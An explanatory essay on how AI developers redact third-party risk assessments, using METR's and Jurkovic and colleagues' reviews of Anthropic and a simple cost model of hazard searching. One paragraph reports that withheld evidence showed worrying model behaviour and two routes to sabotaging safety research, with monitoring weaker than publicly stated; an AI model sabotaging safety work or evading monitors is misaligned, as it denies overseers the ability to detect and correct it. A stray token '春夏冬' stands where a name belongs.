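METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test, covering how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which seems broader than the agreed categories in its October announcement.

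By contrast, Anthropic made no redactions to the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it could have vetoed the whole review or cut any part of it. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Closer access may well lead to more redactions, because assessors see more that a company wants to protect.

Readers can give a report more weight when they know whether important material was removed. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it described in general terms all the ones that were important to its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that no company had removed anything else important to its conclusions.

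Withholding evidence can also make a company look safer than it is. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples of worrying behaviour that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the August risk report, and how its monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 reports that this evidence led them to think two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended publishing four of the redacted items.

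The risk of publicizing a hazard depends heavily on the hazard. If an assessor discovers a new way to make a pathogen with a model's help, describing it could cause the harm. But learning that patients use a chatbot to adjust their insulin doses doesn't make anyone more dangerous, and doctors could start asking about it the next day. A warning about fake nudes might give a few people the idea, but it would also help schools and parents know what to look for. In cases like this, a developer can usually publish the hazard without the method.

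Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. Publishing information that would speed up a rival might make the world less safe, as Anthropic implies, but withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead. A reader can't tell which of these was the reason for a redaction. A regulator or court that could see the original would be better able to tell.

Compulsory disclosure has a cost too, because it might discourage companies from looking. Suppose a search for hazards costs *c* and has probability *q* of finding one. Fixing the hazard early is worth *b* to the company, and bad publicity costs it *k*. A company that considers only its own interests will search if

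q × (b − k) > c

The cost of publicity can deter a company from looking for hazards. For example, a search might cost £20,000 and have a 10% chance of finding a hazard. If an early fix saves £500,000 and nobody else hears of the hazard, the expected gain is £50,000, so the search is worthwhile. If publicity would cost the company £400,000, the expected gain falls to £10,000, which is less than the search costs, so the company saves money by not looking. Outside assessors lessen this problem because they may search where the company would rather not, but only if the company can't narrow their scope to avoid bad news.

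According to PulseAugur, an automated news service, METR acknowledges this danger in its proposals on what developers should share, and suggests sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. That would suit a report of a route to a biological weapon, because a few officials can act on it without telling anyone else. It would do little about the insulin doses, because patients most need that warning.
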